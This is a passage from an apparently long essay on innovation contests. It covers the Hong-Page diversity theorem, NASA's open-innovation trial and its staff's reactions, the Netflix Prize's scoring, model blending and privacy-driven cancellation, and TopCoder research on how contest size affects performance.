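They then draw a large pool of solvers at random, with repeats allowed. They prove that, for some group size and a large enough pool, a random group will outperform a same-sized group of the pool's best individuals.

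Suppose, for example, that there are four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two types of solver, A and B.

| Starting solution | A alone reaches | B alone reaches | A and B together reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

A is the better solver, so in a pool of thousands, half of each type, the ten best individuals are all type A, and they all get stuck at 3. Ten solvers drawn at random will include both types about 99.8% of the time, and a group with both types always reaches 4.

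In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem adds almost nothing to its assumptions. The "best" group is one solver repeated, so the extra members contribute nothing. The random group succeeds because it is large enough to include every type, and the assumptions guarantee that all the types together can reach the answer.

Thompson also showed that the theorem was false as first stated. If two solutions are equally good, one solver may move from the first to the second and another may move back. Somebody can always move, as the second assumption requires, but the group never improves. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this.

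Hong and Page had also run a simulation in which each solver used three fixed step lengths to search a ring of 2,000 random numbers for the largest. Ten solvers picked at random did slightly better than the ten with the best individual records, who tended to use similar step lengths. Thompson attributed this to randomness, not diversity. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Daniel Singer replied that random selection helps because it tends to produce a varied group.

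The result also depends on the kind of problem. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, changed the simulation so that neighbouring numbers were similar. Skill at one such problem then carried over to others, and groups of the best solvers could beat random ones. When the numbers are purely random, a solver's success on one ring is a poor predictor of success on the next, so a group of the best solvers has little expertise for a diverse group to beat.

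Under the repaired theorem, an outsider is worth adding when the insiders all get stuck in the same place and the outsider can move on from there. This is the problem of correlated attempts again. But the theorem assumes that the pool includes such a person, and it doesn't link that person to a distant field. It also describes people taking turns to improve a solution, with everyone able to recognise an improvement, whereas InnoCentive's solvers worked separately and in secret. It therefore supports varied teams with a reliable test for improvements more directly than it supports contests.

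### NASA's fourteen problems

NASA's Space Life Sciences Directorate, which works on astronaut health, let outsiders try to solve problems that its own staff were still working on. One reason was a 45% cut in the research and technology budget, which had pushed the directorate towards collaboration, according to Davis, Richard and Keeton in *Open Innovation at NASA*. Lifshitz-Assaf (2018), in *Dismantling Knowledge Boundaries at NASA*, studied the effort between 2009 and 2012 using observation, project documents and 104 interviews.

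The directorate chose 14 of its most important research problems and ran two tracks for a year. On the internal track, about 100 NASA professionals worked with their usual contractors and academic partners. On the open track, NASA posted the problems on InnoCentive, the technology marketplace yet2.com and Topcoder, with prizes of $15,000 to $30,000. More than 3,000 people from 80 countries worked on them and sent in over 300 solutions.

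NASA's scientists judged that the open track had fully solved three problems and partly solved six.

| Platform | Problems | Solved | Partly solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnoCentive (one also on yet2.com) | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| yet2.com only | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Topcoder | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*Results of NASA's open track, from the list in Lifshitz-Assaf.*

The solved problems were a compact exercise machine, a forecast of solar storms and an algorithm for packing a medical kit. NASA could test the forecast and the algorithm on data. The unsolved problems included a drug to protect people from radiation and a way to tell Martian life from microbes carried there from Earth, and both look much more like open research questions.

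The categories are somewhat loose. NASA counted two full and five partial awards for the seven InnoCentive problems, so somebody apparently received money for the one that Lifshitz-Assaf lists as unsolved. NASA also announced that the yet2.com programme had found partners to work on six technical needs, so "not solved" may sometimes mean that a partnership had only just begun.

SpaceNews reported that 1,317 people opened the first three challenges and that NASA received 128 submissions. That was about 43 per problem, well above the 10 per problem in InnoCentive's early years.

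Over the same period, the internal track made no major advance on any of the 14 problems. Both tracks tackled the same problems, but the one-year comparison favoured the open track, which ran in cycles of three to six months, whereas NASA's ordinary projects took three to five years. The internal teams had also presumably found the easy answers before the trial began. And the open track relied on NASA's own experts to write the problem statements and judge the answers, work that the prize money did not cover.

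Many of NASA's problems, such as tracking medical supplies or washing clothes on a long space mission, were already parts of larger problems, as InnoCentive's early ones were. The trial is therefore better evidence on whom to ask than on whether to split a problem up.

### The solar-storm forecast

The open track's most celebrated answer was a forecast of solar particle events, bursts of radiation that endanger astronauts. The best algorithms at the time could predict a flare one to two hours ahead with 50% accuracy. NASA asked for a forecast 4 to 24 hours ahead and offered $30,000. Within three months, more than 500 people had expressed interest and 11 had submitted solutions.

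The winner was a semi-retired radio engineer from rural New Hampshire. He used measurements from ground-based radio equipment, while the field had traditionally relied on satellite data. His algorithm forecast flares eight hours ahead with 75% accuracy, and NASA's heliophysicists, who study the Sun and its effects, measured 80% to 85% accuracy when they tested it.

Lifshitz-Assaf describes this as an order of magnitude beyond what NASA expected. That seems overstated, since eight hours is within the range NASA had asked for and is four to eight times as long as the earlier warning. Accuracy can also be misleading for rare events, because a forecaster who always predicts a quiet Sun will usually be right. Still, the solution did well in the specialists' own tests, and the prize was small compared with a normal research budget.

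The engineer was an outsider to heliophysics but knew radio, and InnoCentive's crystallographer may likewise have been an outsider only to toxicology. A search for "an expert in solar storms" would probably have missed the engineer, but a search for people who could forecast the storms from radio signals might have found him.

### Why some staff refused the answers

An outside solution helps a seeker only if its staff will use it. After the trial, the directorate held a workshop to plan the next round, and some scientists were offended. They had come to NASA to solve hard problems, and now their managers wanted them to hand the best ones to outsiders. Managers dealt with the procurement and legal objections, but the resistance continued.

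Lifshitz-Assaf tracked 98 professionals over the next two years and grouped them by what they did with outside knowledge:

- 13% moved their work into the open almost completely, sharing data and software as well as problems.
- 30% opened selected parts of their projects and tested outside answers as they would their own.
- 22% appeared to take part but offered only minor problems and never used the answers.
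- 11% refused openly.

The trial had little effect on the rest.

Some in the second group reversed the usual order of work, posting a problem first and starting an internal project only if no answer came. They also obtained a graphite material for food packaging from a European solver and tested it in NASA's food laboratory. In a laboratory that only appeared to take part, the lead scientist could not find a solution he had received. Another scientist compared the submissions to a haystack, but then said he had evaluated six or seven.

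Lifshitz-Assaf attributes the difference to professional identity. The resisters saw themselves as problem solvers, and an outside answer took away the part of the job they valued most. Those who adopted outside answers had come to see themselves as "solution seekers", responsible for finding an answer from any source. A history of moving between projects and disciplines explained who adopted outside answers, while age, profession, seniority and even success on the open platforms did not.

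This explanation is plausible but hard to separate from what it is meant to explain. Lifshitz-Assaf inferred people's identities largely from how they talked about open innovation, and someone who has already started using outside answers may well begin to describe the job differently. Some refusals may also have been sensible. One engineer who supported the open model turned down a device because it didn't meet her technical need. Lifshitz-Assaf thought some of the neglected solutions had real potential, but nobody tested them, so their value is unknown.

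Lifshitz-Assaf, Tushman and Lakhani (2018), in *A Study of NASA Scientists Shows How to Overcome Barriers*, advise managers to credit people for finding a solution as well as for inventing one. A seeker could also decide before posting a problem who will test the answers and how to fund the tests.

### Too many suggestions

Organisations can lose good outside ideas without being hostile to them. Piezunka and Dahlander (2015), in *Distant search, narrow attention*, examined how 922 organisations handled 105,127 suggestions from outsiders. They measured the content, structural and personal distance between each suggestion and the organisation. Each kind of distance made the organisation less likely to pay attention to a suggestion, and the effect grew stronger as more suggestions arrived.

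In INSEAD Knowledge's *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*, Piezunka compares this to coming back from holiday to a full inbox and answering the easy messages first. Some organisations also feel they must act on a fixed share of suggestions, which favours small and familiar ones. Piezunka recommends aiming for a hundred ideas from very different people instead of ten thousand from anyone.

The neglected suggestions may have been worse, since Franke and colleagues found that outsiders' ideas were less useful on average. But that alone wouldn't explain why organisations neglect distant suggestions more when they are busy, unless a larger crowd also sends in worse ones.

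If crowding weakens judgement, a larger contest can produce a worse choice. Suppose the judges' scores correlate at 0.6 with true quality when they read ten entries, but only at 0.3 when they read a hundred. The entry they choose would then be, on average, 0.92 standard deviations above the mean with ten entries and 0.75 with a hundred. A contest for a solar forecast is less exposed to this problem because the seeker can test every entry on the same data, however unfamiliar its method.

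The ideas an organisation selects also influence which ideas it receives next. Park, Piezunka and Dahlander (2024) studied websites that invited visitors to suggest improvements and showed everyone which ideas the organisation had picked. Contributors used those choices to work out what the organisation wanted, and people whose ideas didn't match tended to stop submitting. ScienMag's *Businesses unintentionally discourage diverse ideas* (2024) puts the sample at 1.44 million ideas and reports that organisations that selected more consistently tended to favour similar ideas, and that contributors adjusted their proposals over time. An organisation that invites everyone to contribute can therefore still end up hearing mostly from people whose ideas resemble those it has already picked.

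## The Netflix Prize: rival entries merged into one winner

A seeker on InnoCentive usually paid for one answer and discarded the rest. In the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict how people would rate films, the entrants combined their answers themselves. By the end, the two leading teams had each formed by merging former rivals.

### The task and the score

In 2006 Netflix rented DVDs by post. Its recommendation system, Cinematch, predicted how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give each film. Sill writes in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (2010) that the chief executive, Reed Hastings, spent the Christmas holiday of 2005 trying to improve the system with spreadsheets, without success. On 2 October 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to whoever could beat Cinematch by 10%.

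Entrants received about 100 million dated ratings that 480,189 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 films. Most customers had rated only a tiny share of the films, so a table of every customer against every film would be about 99% empty. The task was to predict another 2.8 million ratings that Netflix held back.

The scoring rule was root mean squared error, or RMSE. For N predictions,

RMSE = √( (1/N) × Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)² ).

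Because RMSE squares each error, a two-star error counts four times as much as a one-star error. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) reports that predicting each film's average rating gives an RMSE of about 1.05. Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the ratings that decided the prize. The 10% improvement required to win the million dollars meant reaching 0.8572, about a fifth of a star below the RMSE from predicting film averages.

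Netflix could not have known that anyone would reach the 10% target. Customers may give the same film three stars one week and four the next, which limits how accurate any method can be. Feuerverger and colleagues think a 10% improvement was close to the best possible on this data. In *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, Koren (2009) calls the choice of target lucky, since a slightly different one would have been either too easy or impossible.

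### The quiz set and the test set

Netflix randomly split the held-back ratings in half, into a quiz set and a test set, without saying which ratings were in which. Teams could submit predictions for all of them once a day. Netflix posted each team's quiz score on a public leaderboard but awarded prizes on the test score, which it kept secret. A team that kept adjusting its predictions to raise its quiz score would partly be fitting quirks of the quiz ratings, and that part of its gain would disappear on the test set.

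The quiz scores did give away a good deal. Write x for a model's predictions and y for the hidden ratings, both measured from their averages. Then

Σxy = ½ × ( Σx² + Σy² − Σ(x − y)² ).

A team knows the first term because it made the predictions, can work out the second from the known spread of the quiz ratings, and gets the third from its score. It can therefore calculate how closely each model's predictions follow the hidden ratings without seeing them, and use the results to decide how much weight to give each model in a combination.

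The eventual winners did this. In *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009) estimated that combining 800 sets of predictions this way would make the quiz RMSE about 0.0007 lower than the test RMSE. They shrank the weights towards zero, which they thought removed about 0.0003 of that gap. Their final improvement on Cinematch was 10.09% on the quiz set and 10.06% on the test set, so nearly all of it carried over to the test set.

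### From 2006 to the tie

Progress was fast at first. Brandyn Webb, an independent programmer competing under the name Simon Funk, reached fourth place and described his method on his website, and other teams built on it. Netflix also offered yearly progress prizes of $50,000 and required the winners to publish their methods. BellKor, a team of three researchers at AT&T, won the first in 2007 after narrowly overtaking a team formed from two others. BellKor then merged with BigChaos, a pair of Austrian graduate students, and the combined team won the 2008 prize.

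| Date | Team | Quiz RMSE | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 progress prize | BellKor | 0.8712 | 8.43% |
| 2008 progress prize | BellKor in BigChaos | 0.8616 | 9.44% |
| 26 June 2009 | BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | 0.8558 | 10.05% |
| 26 July 2009 | BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | 0.8554 | 10.09% |
| 26 July 2009 | The Ensemble | 0.8553 | 10.10% |

*Leading scores on the public quiz set, where Cinematch scored 0.9514.*

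By spring 2009 BellKor in BigChaos was tied at 0.8596 with Pragmatic Theory, two men from Quebec working in their spare time. The two teams merged, and on 26 June the combined team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, became the first to pass 10%. Under the rules, everyone else then had 30 days to do better.

Sill belonged to a rival coalition, the Grand Prize Team, which admitted anyone who could improve its score. The founders kept a third of any winnings and promised the rest to new members in proportion to their contributions, so lowering the RMSE by 0.0001 was worth about $7,000. In the last month of the contest, the team merged with another coalition to form The Ensemble, a group of about 30 people.

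On 26 July BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted its final entry, and about 20 minutes later The Ensemble submitted one with a slightly better quiz score. On the hidden test set the two scored 0.856704 and 0.856714. The rules counted only four decimal places, so the entries tied at 0.8567 and the earlier one won. According to KDnuggets (2009), 5,169 teams had sent in 44,014 entries over the three years.

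### What the models did

Neighbourhood methods predict a customer's rating of a film from their ratings of similar films, where "similar" means that the same people tend to like both. Someone who enjoyed *Fight Club* will probably enjoy *Pulp Fiction*. Sill also built a version that used only opposites, reasoning that a person who hated one film might like another, and it did nearly as well as Cinematch.

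Matrix factorisation, the method Webb had made popular, describes each film and each customer with a short list of numbers. Suppose a film scores 1 for comedy and 0.2 for violence, and a customer scores 0.5 for liking comedy and −1 for liking violence. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the prediction is 0.3 stars above what the film and the customer would otherwise suggest. A program adjusted all the numbers until they fitted the known ratings, without anyone choosing the traits. Some traits turned out to have an obvious meaning, such as one that separated teen comedies from old classics. The top teams also used restricted Boltzmann machines, a type of neural network.

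Other gains came from the dates of the ratings. A customer who rates dozens of films in one day must have seen most of them long before, and some films get higher ratings from memory than straight after viewing. Pragmatic Theory found that the number of films a customer had rated that day was a useful clue to this effect. Koren added that number to a baseline that accounted for each film's general reputation and how generously each customer rated, but not for individual tastes. The baseline's RMSE fell from 0.9555 to 0.9278, well below Cinematch's 0.9514.

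Koren points out that such a baseline can't personalise recommendations by itself, however accurate it is. Yet by the contest's own measure, it was better than the system Netflix was using to do so. It also helped other models by removing distortions unrelated to taste.

### Why the best single model did not win

The best single model in the winning entry belonged to Pragmatic Theory and had a quiz RMSE of 0.8713. After two years of work on individual models, this one almost exactly matched BellKor's 2007 progress-prize entry, which had combined 107 models. Its RMSE was still well above the 0.8563 a team needed on the quiz set.

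The winners got the rest of the way by *blending*, which means combining the outputs of several models into one prediction. The simplest blend is a weighted sum:

blended prediction = w₁ × (model 1) + w₂ × (model 2) + … + wₙ × (model n).

Their final blend had about 820 inputs. Many of these were themselves blends, some of which used neural networks or decision trees to vary the weights with the customer and the film. *Feature-Weighted Linear Stacking* (Sill, Takacs and colleagues, 2009) describes The Ensemble's simpler way to do this, which lets each model's weight depend on facts such as how many films the customer has rated. Using 24 such facts lowered the test RMSE of a 119-model blend from 0.8634 to 0.8614.

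Töscher and colleagues found that 18 of the inputs were enough to pass the 10% improvement threshold, but 11 of those were themselves blends of many other models.

The benefit of blending depends on how the models' errors are related. Suppose two predictors have the same RMSE, and their errors average zero and have a correlation of c. The error of their average is half the sum of their errors, so its mean square is

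(RMSE² + RMSE² + 2c × RMSE²) / 4 = RMSE² × (1 + c)/2,

and the blend's error is RMSE × √((1 + c)/2). With two models at 0.90 and a correlation of 0.9, that gives 0.90 × √0.95, or about 0.877. If the two always make the same errors (c = 1), averaging them achieves nothing.

For n equally accurate models, the corresponding figure is RMSE × √(c + (1 − c)/n).

| Correlation between errors | 2 models | 10 models | Unlimited models |
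|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.889 | 0.880 | 0.877 |
| 0.90 | 0.877 | 0.859 | 0.854 |
| 0.80 | 0.854 | 0.815 | 0.805 |

*RMSE of an equal blend of models that each score 0.90.*

Two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 do as well as an unlimited number whose errors have a correlation of 0.95. A team would therefore gain more from one unusual model than from a hundred variations on the ones it already had. The correlations were high, partly because customers rated inconsistently, which affected every model's error in the same way. *Big & Personal*, Amatriain's 2013 account from inside Netflix, gives scores of 0.8914 for a matrix factorisation, 0.8990 for a Boltzmann machine and 0.88 for a blend of the two. If the blend weighted both models equally, their errors had a correlation of roughly 0.93.

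The merger in June 2009 fits the same formula. Both teams had scored about 0.8596, and together they reached 0.8558. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.98 if the whole gain came from averaging, and higher if some of it came from better models. Even that small difference between the teams' errors was enough to take them past 10%.

Weak models can help too. Adding some of model B to model A improves the result whenever the correlation between their errors is below A's RMSE divided by B's. A model with an RMSE of 0.95 can improve one with an RMSE of 0.88 if the correlation is below about 0.93. Sill's favourite example was a model that used only the day of the week, since people gave slightly lower ratings on Mondays. It was terrible by itself but useful in a blend. *The Pragmatic Theory solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Piotte and Chabbert, 2009) lists a final input with an RMSE of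 1.1277, hardly better than predicting the same average rating every time (about 1.129).

This changed the teams' goals. BigChaos began tuning each new model to improve the blend, even when that made the model worse on its own. At Caltech, Yaser Abu-Mostafa set the contest as a class project and graded students on how much their model added to the class's joint prediction, so that they wouldn't all choose the most promising method. The Grand Prize Team's profit-sharing rule gave members shares for contributing something different, much as Abu-Mostafa's grading did, although Netflix paid only for the best entry.

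### What averaging cannot combine

Blending works here because the answers are numbers on the same scale. If one model predicts three stars and another five, and the customer gives four, the average is right although both models were wrong. The squared error of an equal average is also never larger than the average of the two models' squared errors, so averaging is a fairly safe choice for someone who can't tell which model is better.

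Solutions to most of the problems in earlier contests can't be averaged as predictions can. A navigator in 1770 could have averaged a longitude from Harrison's watch with one from Mayer's lunar tables, but not the watch with the tables. Two proofs can't be averaged either, and if each contains a false step, having both doesn't give the seeker a correct one. Two designs for an exercise machine usually can't be averaged. Someone may be able to combine the best parts of each, but only by understanding how the parts work together, which is the difficulty that Simon's architect faced. The Grand Prize Team's captain, by contrast, could add a new set of predictions to the blend and check the score without knowing how the model behind them worked.

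The contest was therefore something between best-of-many and task decomposition. Nearly every model attempted the whole task, but the winners combined the attempts instead of choosing one. They came closest to dividing the work when they trained some models only on other models' errors. Neighbourhood methods, for example, were especially good at correcting Boltzmann machines. Nobody had to plan this division in advance, because each new model started from the errors earlier ones had left.

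A blend still needs a verifier. The teams could set sensible weights only because they had more than a million known ratings, as well as the quiz scores, to test them against.

### The winners' distance from the field

According to Netflix, the seven winners came from the United States, Canada, Austria and Israel, and worked in engineering, statistics or machine learning. Most were specialists. BellKor's three members came from AT&T's research laboratory, though Koren had moved to Yahoo by 2009, and BigChaos's two members worked on machine learning.

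Martin Piotte and Martin Chabbert of Pragmatic Theory are the best evidence that outsiders can contribute. Neither had any formal training in machine learning, both had full-time jobs, and they had been in the field for less than 18 months when they won. When Sill asked whether they would now become researchers, Piotte said he might take up another hobby. They supplied the best single model and the idea of counting how many ratings a user gave in a day, though Koren found that most of the benefit of the count disappeared in models that already accounted for users' tastes.

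The leading entrants were still technical people doing technical work, and they could learn from the published methods of earlier winners. No winning idea seems to have come from a remote discipline, such as film studies or psychology. This is only an impression based on the leading entrants, because nobody surveyed the field about how far the problem was from each entrant's own expertise, as Jeppesen and Lakhani did at InnoCentive. But it suggests that the variety a blend needs can come from different models built by people in neighbouring fields.

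### What Netflix used

Netflix did not use the winning blend. According to Amatriain, the company took the two strongest models from BellKor's 2007 entry, the matrix factorisation and the Boltzmann machine, and was still using them in 2013. Its engineers first had to adapt them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and to take in new ratings as customers added them.

Those two models together scored 0.88, an improvement of about 7.5% on Cinematch. BellKor's full set of 107 had achieved 8.43%, so two models supplied nearly nine-tenths of the gain. Netflix later tested some of the methods from the 2009 solution and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. It therefore got most of what it used from an entry that won $50,000, although the million-dollar prize probably attracted many of the entrants.

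Sill gives a more favorable account, saying that Netflix added many of the winning techniques to Cinematch and that customers became more loyal. Amatriain was writing from inside the company and names only two models, so his account of what Netflix used seems more reliable.

Piotte and Chabbert, members of the winning team, write that so many models would not be practical in a commercial system, and that the contest had rewarded accuracy regardless of what it took to achieve. But the blend's size alone may not have made it impractical. *The power of ensembles* (2014), by an engineer working on music recommendations, argues that large blends are quite practical because computers can run the models in parallel and engineers can easily add or remove one. He also says that his team had no single measure like RMSE to aim for, and judged its system by several measures and by trials on users.

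Netflix had chosen RMSE because it was easier to evaluate than the quality of recommendations, but a lower RMSE doesn't always mean better recommendations. A model can lower its RMSE by predicting more accurately whether a customer would give a film one star or two, even though Netflix wouldn't recommend that film either way. The order of the films at the top of the list matters much more, and the contest gave it no special weight.

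Netflix was also moving from posting DVDs to streaming during the contest. It could now see what people played, searched for and browsed, and it began choosing whole rows of films for the home page. Predicted ratings remained useful, but Amatriain describes ranking films by a mixture of predicted rating, popularity and many other signals. People in the same household may also have different tastes, so the page needs variety as well as accuracy.

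The prize thus solved the problem that Netflix had posted, and the rules let Netflix verify this to four decimal places. Its engineers still had to judge whether the last few thousandths of improvement would be worth anything to the company, which the rules couldn't test.

### The cancelled sequel

When Netflix awarded the prize in September 2009, it announced a second contest focused on customers who rarely rated films. Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* gives the terms as $500,000 for the best solution after six months and another $500,000 after 18 months, with no target score. Entrants would use information about the customers instead of relying on ratings.

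By then, two researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, had shown that customers in the first data set could be identified, even though Netflix had replaced names with numbers and altered some of the ratings and dates. Few people have rated the same handful of films at about the same times, so someone who knows a little about a customer's viewing can often find that customer's whole record. EPIC's *Netflix Cancels Contest over Privacy Concerns* (2010) reports that the researchers identified 99% of the people in the data from how and when each person had rated six films. Someone who had discussed a few films in public under their own name might therefore reveal everything else they had rated.

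In *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010), the researchers write that they published their first draft two weeks after the data came out, and had assumed Netflix would change its approach before releasing any more.

The data planned for the sequel would have been more revealing. Princeton CITP's *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder* quotes a description that includes customers' ages, genders, ZIP codes and previously chosen films, and urges Netflix to cancel the contest. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, asked Netflix about the risks, and a law firm sued over the sequel. Associated Press' *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010) reports that the suit accused Netflix of breaking a federal law against disclosing people's video rentals. Netflix cancelled the sequel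 in March 2010. The commission closed its investigation based on Netflix's assurances, but Mithal, a commission official, wrote that this did not settle whether the company had broken the law.

InnoCentive could protect its clients with anonymity and confidentiality agreements. Netflix had a harder task because entrants needed its customer records, which it had given to anyone who wanted them. The second contest might well have been more useful to the company because it dealt with customers whom the first solution couldn't help much, but for the same reason it needed more personal information.

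## TopCoder: experiments on how many should compete and what they should share

Nobody controlled how many teams entered the Netflix Prize or how much they told one another, so it is hard to know how either affected the result. TopCoder, which began running programming contests in 2001, let researchers study both. It held so many contests under the same rules that researchers could compare groups of different sizes working on the same problem. In one contest, the researchers themselves set the rules on sharing.

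For paying clients, TopCoder split software projects into jobs such as specification, architecture, component design, assembly and testing, and held a separate contest for each, with prizes of $450 to $1,300 (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011, *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*). In 2009, more than 11,000 programmers competed in 1,425 software contests for 47 clients. Most of the evidence on how many people should compete comes instead from the short algorithm contests that TopCoder ran to attract and rate programmers.

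### Why more rivals could make a contest worse

Many economists have advised seekers to limit entry, in some models to just two competitors. A prize gives each solver a reason to work, but the reason gets weaker as the chance of winning falls. Terwiesch and Xu built a model that weighs this loss of effort against the benefit of having more entries to choose from. In its general form,

quality of an entry = solver's expertise + return on effort + luck.

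They then analysed three kinds of problem separately, because solvers respond differently in each.

In an "ideation" problem, such as designing a logo, all solvers are equally expert, and luck is whether the seeker happens to like the result. Effort adds θ × ln(effort) to quality, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount, and μ measures how widely luck varies. Each solver chooses the effort that gives the best balance between expected prize money and the cost of working. If the seeker sets the prize optimally, each of n solvers puts in

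effort = θ²(n − 1) / (μ × c × n²),

where c is the cost of one unit of effort. With ten solvers, each works 36% as hard as with two. With a hundred, each works only 4% as hard.

The best entry can still improve, because its expected lead over the average entry, μ × ln(n), grows with the number of solvers. Suppose θ is 1 and μ is 2. Going from ten solvers to a hundred lowers the expected quality of every entry by about 2.2 but increases the best entry's lead by 4.6, so the best entry improves by 2.4. In a large contest, adding solvers improves the best entry if luck matters more than effort (μ greater than θ). Terwiesch and Xu conclude that open entry is always best for ideation problems when the seeker wants only the best entry. This holds because solvers would expect to lose money in a large contest if μ were smaller than θ, so they wouldn't enter.

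In a "trial-and-error" problem, solvers run experiments and submit their best result. As more solvers join, each runs fewer experiments, but the total rises. The total is proportional to (n − 1)/n, so an unlimited number of solvers would run only twice as many experiments as two solvers. Terwiesch and Xu find that a contest beats internal research on these problems only if outsiders can run the experiments more cheaply than the firm can.

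In an "expertise" problem, luck plays no part and solvers differ in skill. Here Terwiesch and Xu concluded that every solver works less hard as more people enter. Körpeoğlu and Cho (2018), in *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, found mistakes in the derivation. In a general version of the model, where skill multiplies the effect of effort, they show that

effort = prize / (cost × skill) × chance of winning × expected skill of the runner-up,

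where the last term assumes that this solver wins. An extra rival lowers the chance of winning but raises the standard that a winner has to beat. Terwiesch and Xu's explanation included only the lower chance of winning. For most solvers that effect is stronger, but the most skilled may respond to a tougher runner-up by working harder.

How many solvers work harder when a rival is added depends on how skill is distributed. If skill is spread evenly from 0 to 1, effort in the formula with n solvers is proportional to skill^(n − 1) × (n − 1)/n. Adding a third solver to a contest of two then makes the quarter of solvers with skill above 0.75 work harder. Adding an eleventh to a contest of ten makes only the top 1% work harder, and about nine times out of ten none of the eleven will be that skilled.

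Even so, the correction makes open entry the best policy in more cases. When the seeker wants only the best entry and skill follows the Gumbel distribution, Terwiesch and Xu had found open entry best if the spread of skill was at least half the return on effort. Körpeoğlu and Cho show that open entry can be best when the spread is only 0.3 times the return. The correction doesn't change the results for ideation and trial-and-error problems.

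### Rooms of 15 to 20 competitors

In TopCoder's algorithm contests, programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. Each problem started at a set number of points, typically 250, 500 or 1,000, which began to fall as soon as a programmer opened the problem. Automatic tests checked whether the code was correct. Several hundred people usually entered, so TopCoder divided them into virtual "rooms" of up to 20. Every room in a division received the same three problems, but people competed mainly against others in their own room, where their rank determined any cash prizes.

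Differences in room size gave Boudreau and colleagues a natural experiment. TopCoder tried to fill every room, but the entrants didn't divide evenly into twenties, and some people who registered didn't turn up. The absentees hadn't seen the problems or their rivals' names, so they weren't avoiding either. The researchers compared rooms that worked on the same problem and adjusted for the competitors' skill ratings. Their data cover TopCoder's top division from 2001 to 2007, with 645 problems and 9,661 observations, each of which is one room's results on one problem. In 99% of the observations, the room had 15 to 20 competitors.

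Each added competitor lowered the average score by 4.6 points. The overall average was 283, so competitors in a room of 20 scored on average about 8% lower than those in a room of 15. The winner's score fell by only 0.9 points per added competitor, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The effect also depended on the type of problem. TopCoder's designers labelled each problem with one or more of 16 areas of knowledge, such as geometry or graph theory. Boudreau and colleagues reasoned that problems from a single area usually have a standard method, while those that combine several areas leave more doubt about which approach will work and who will win.

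| | Single-area problems | Multi-area problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −8.07 | −2.32 | −4.63 |
| Winning score | −5.46 | +2.19 | −0.88 |

*Change in points for each added competitor, from the estimates of Boudreau and colleagues.*

The difference between the two kinds of problem is fairly well supported. The effect of an added competitor on the winning score was 7.65 points higher on multi-area problems than on single-area ones, with a standard error of 3.10. The gain of 2.19 points on multi-area problems is much less certain. The researchers give no standard error for it, but treating the two kinds of problem as separate samples gives about 1.9, for a 95% interval of roughly −1.6 to +5.9. The data therefore show that extra competitors hurt the best answer on routine (single-area) problems, but do not clearly show that they improve it on uncertain (multi-area)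 ones.

Adding competitors was unlikely to raise the best score much in rooms of these sizes. If the quality of entries follows a normal distribution, going from 15 to 20 independent entries raises the expected best by only 0.13 standard deviations. In a larger sample that included special contests with smaller and larger rooms, the average score fell by a similar 5.4 points per added competitor. The researchers don't report the winning score for that sample.

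The paper reports a puzzlingly low mean winning score of 314. This is only about 30 points above the mean for a whole room, although individual scores had a standard deviation of about 300. The best of 18 people should usually be much further ahead. If the researchers recorded winning scores incorrectly, the results in the bottom row of the table are less reliable than those in the top row.

The number of areas may also partly measure difficulty. One single-area problem asked how many playing cards it takes to build an overhanging bridge of a given length, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. A problem about passing and shooting in basketball combined three areas. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted code and 47 passed the tests, which is about 14% of those who opened it. At that rate, a room of 15 independent competitors has about an 89% chance of producing at least one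 correct answer, and a room of 20 has about a 95% chance. Extra competitors would improve the best score on such a problem because it is hard, even if they all agreed on the approach.

The researchers also could not observe effort directly. Everyone had the same 75 minutes, so any drop in effort must have been in concentration or care. Cash cannot be the whole explanation, because the average score fell by 5.7 points per added competitor in contests with no cash prizes. Programmers also cared about winning their room and about their public ratings, which some employers looked at.

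Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, looked at individuals instead of rooms. Among 2,775 contestants in 755 TopCoder contests, most did worse when the number of rivals rose, while the most skilled did better. According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary, the least skilled hardly reacted. This pattern matches the prediction of Körpeoğlu and Cho's model. A later study of 1,677 coders, *Motives, Gender, and Experience*, used the skill threshold between TopCoder's divisions to examine the effect of much stronger opponents, and confirmed that contestants perform worse against them.

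The room data don't necessarily contradict this, even though each added competitor lowered the 90th percentile of scores by 9.4 points and the median by only 1.7. A high score on one problem may not belong to one of the most skilled people, and someone with a high score has more points to lose.

### Paying rivals to find mistakes

Competitors programmed for 75 minutes and then had 15 minutes to attack the code of others in the same room. They could read the code and submit a test case that they thought would break it. If the code failed, the attacker gained 50 points and the code's author lost all points for that problem. If it passed, the attacker lost 25 points. An attack therefore gained points on average if it had more than a one in three chance of working, and it could be worthwhile at lower odds if a rival's lost points improved the attacker's rank.

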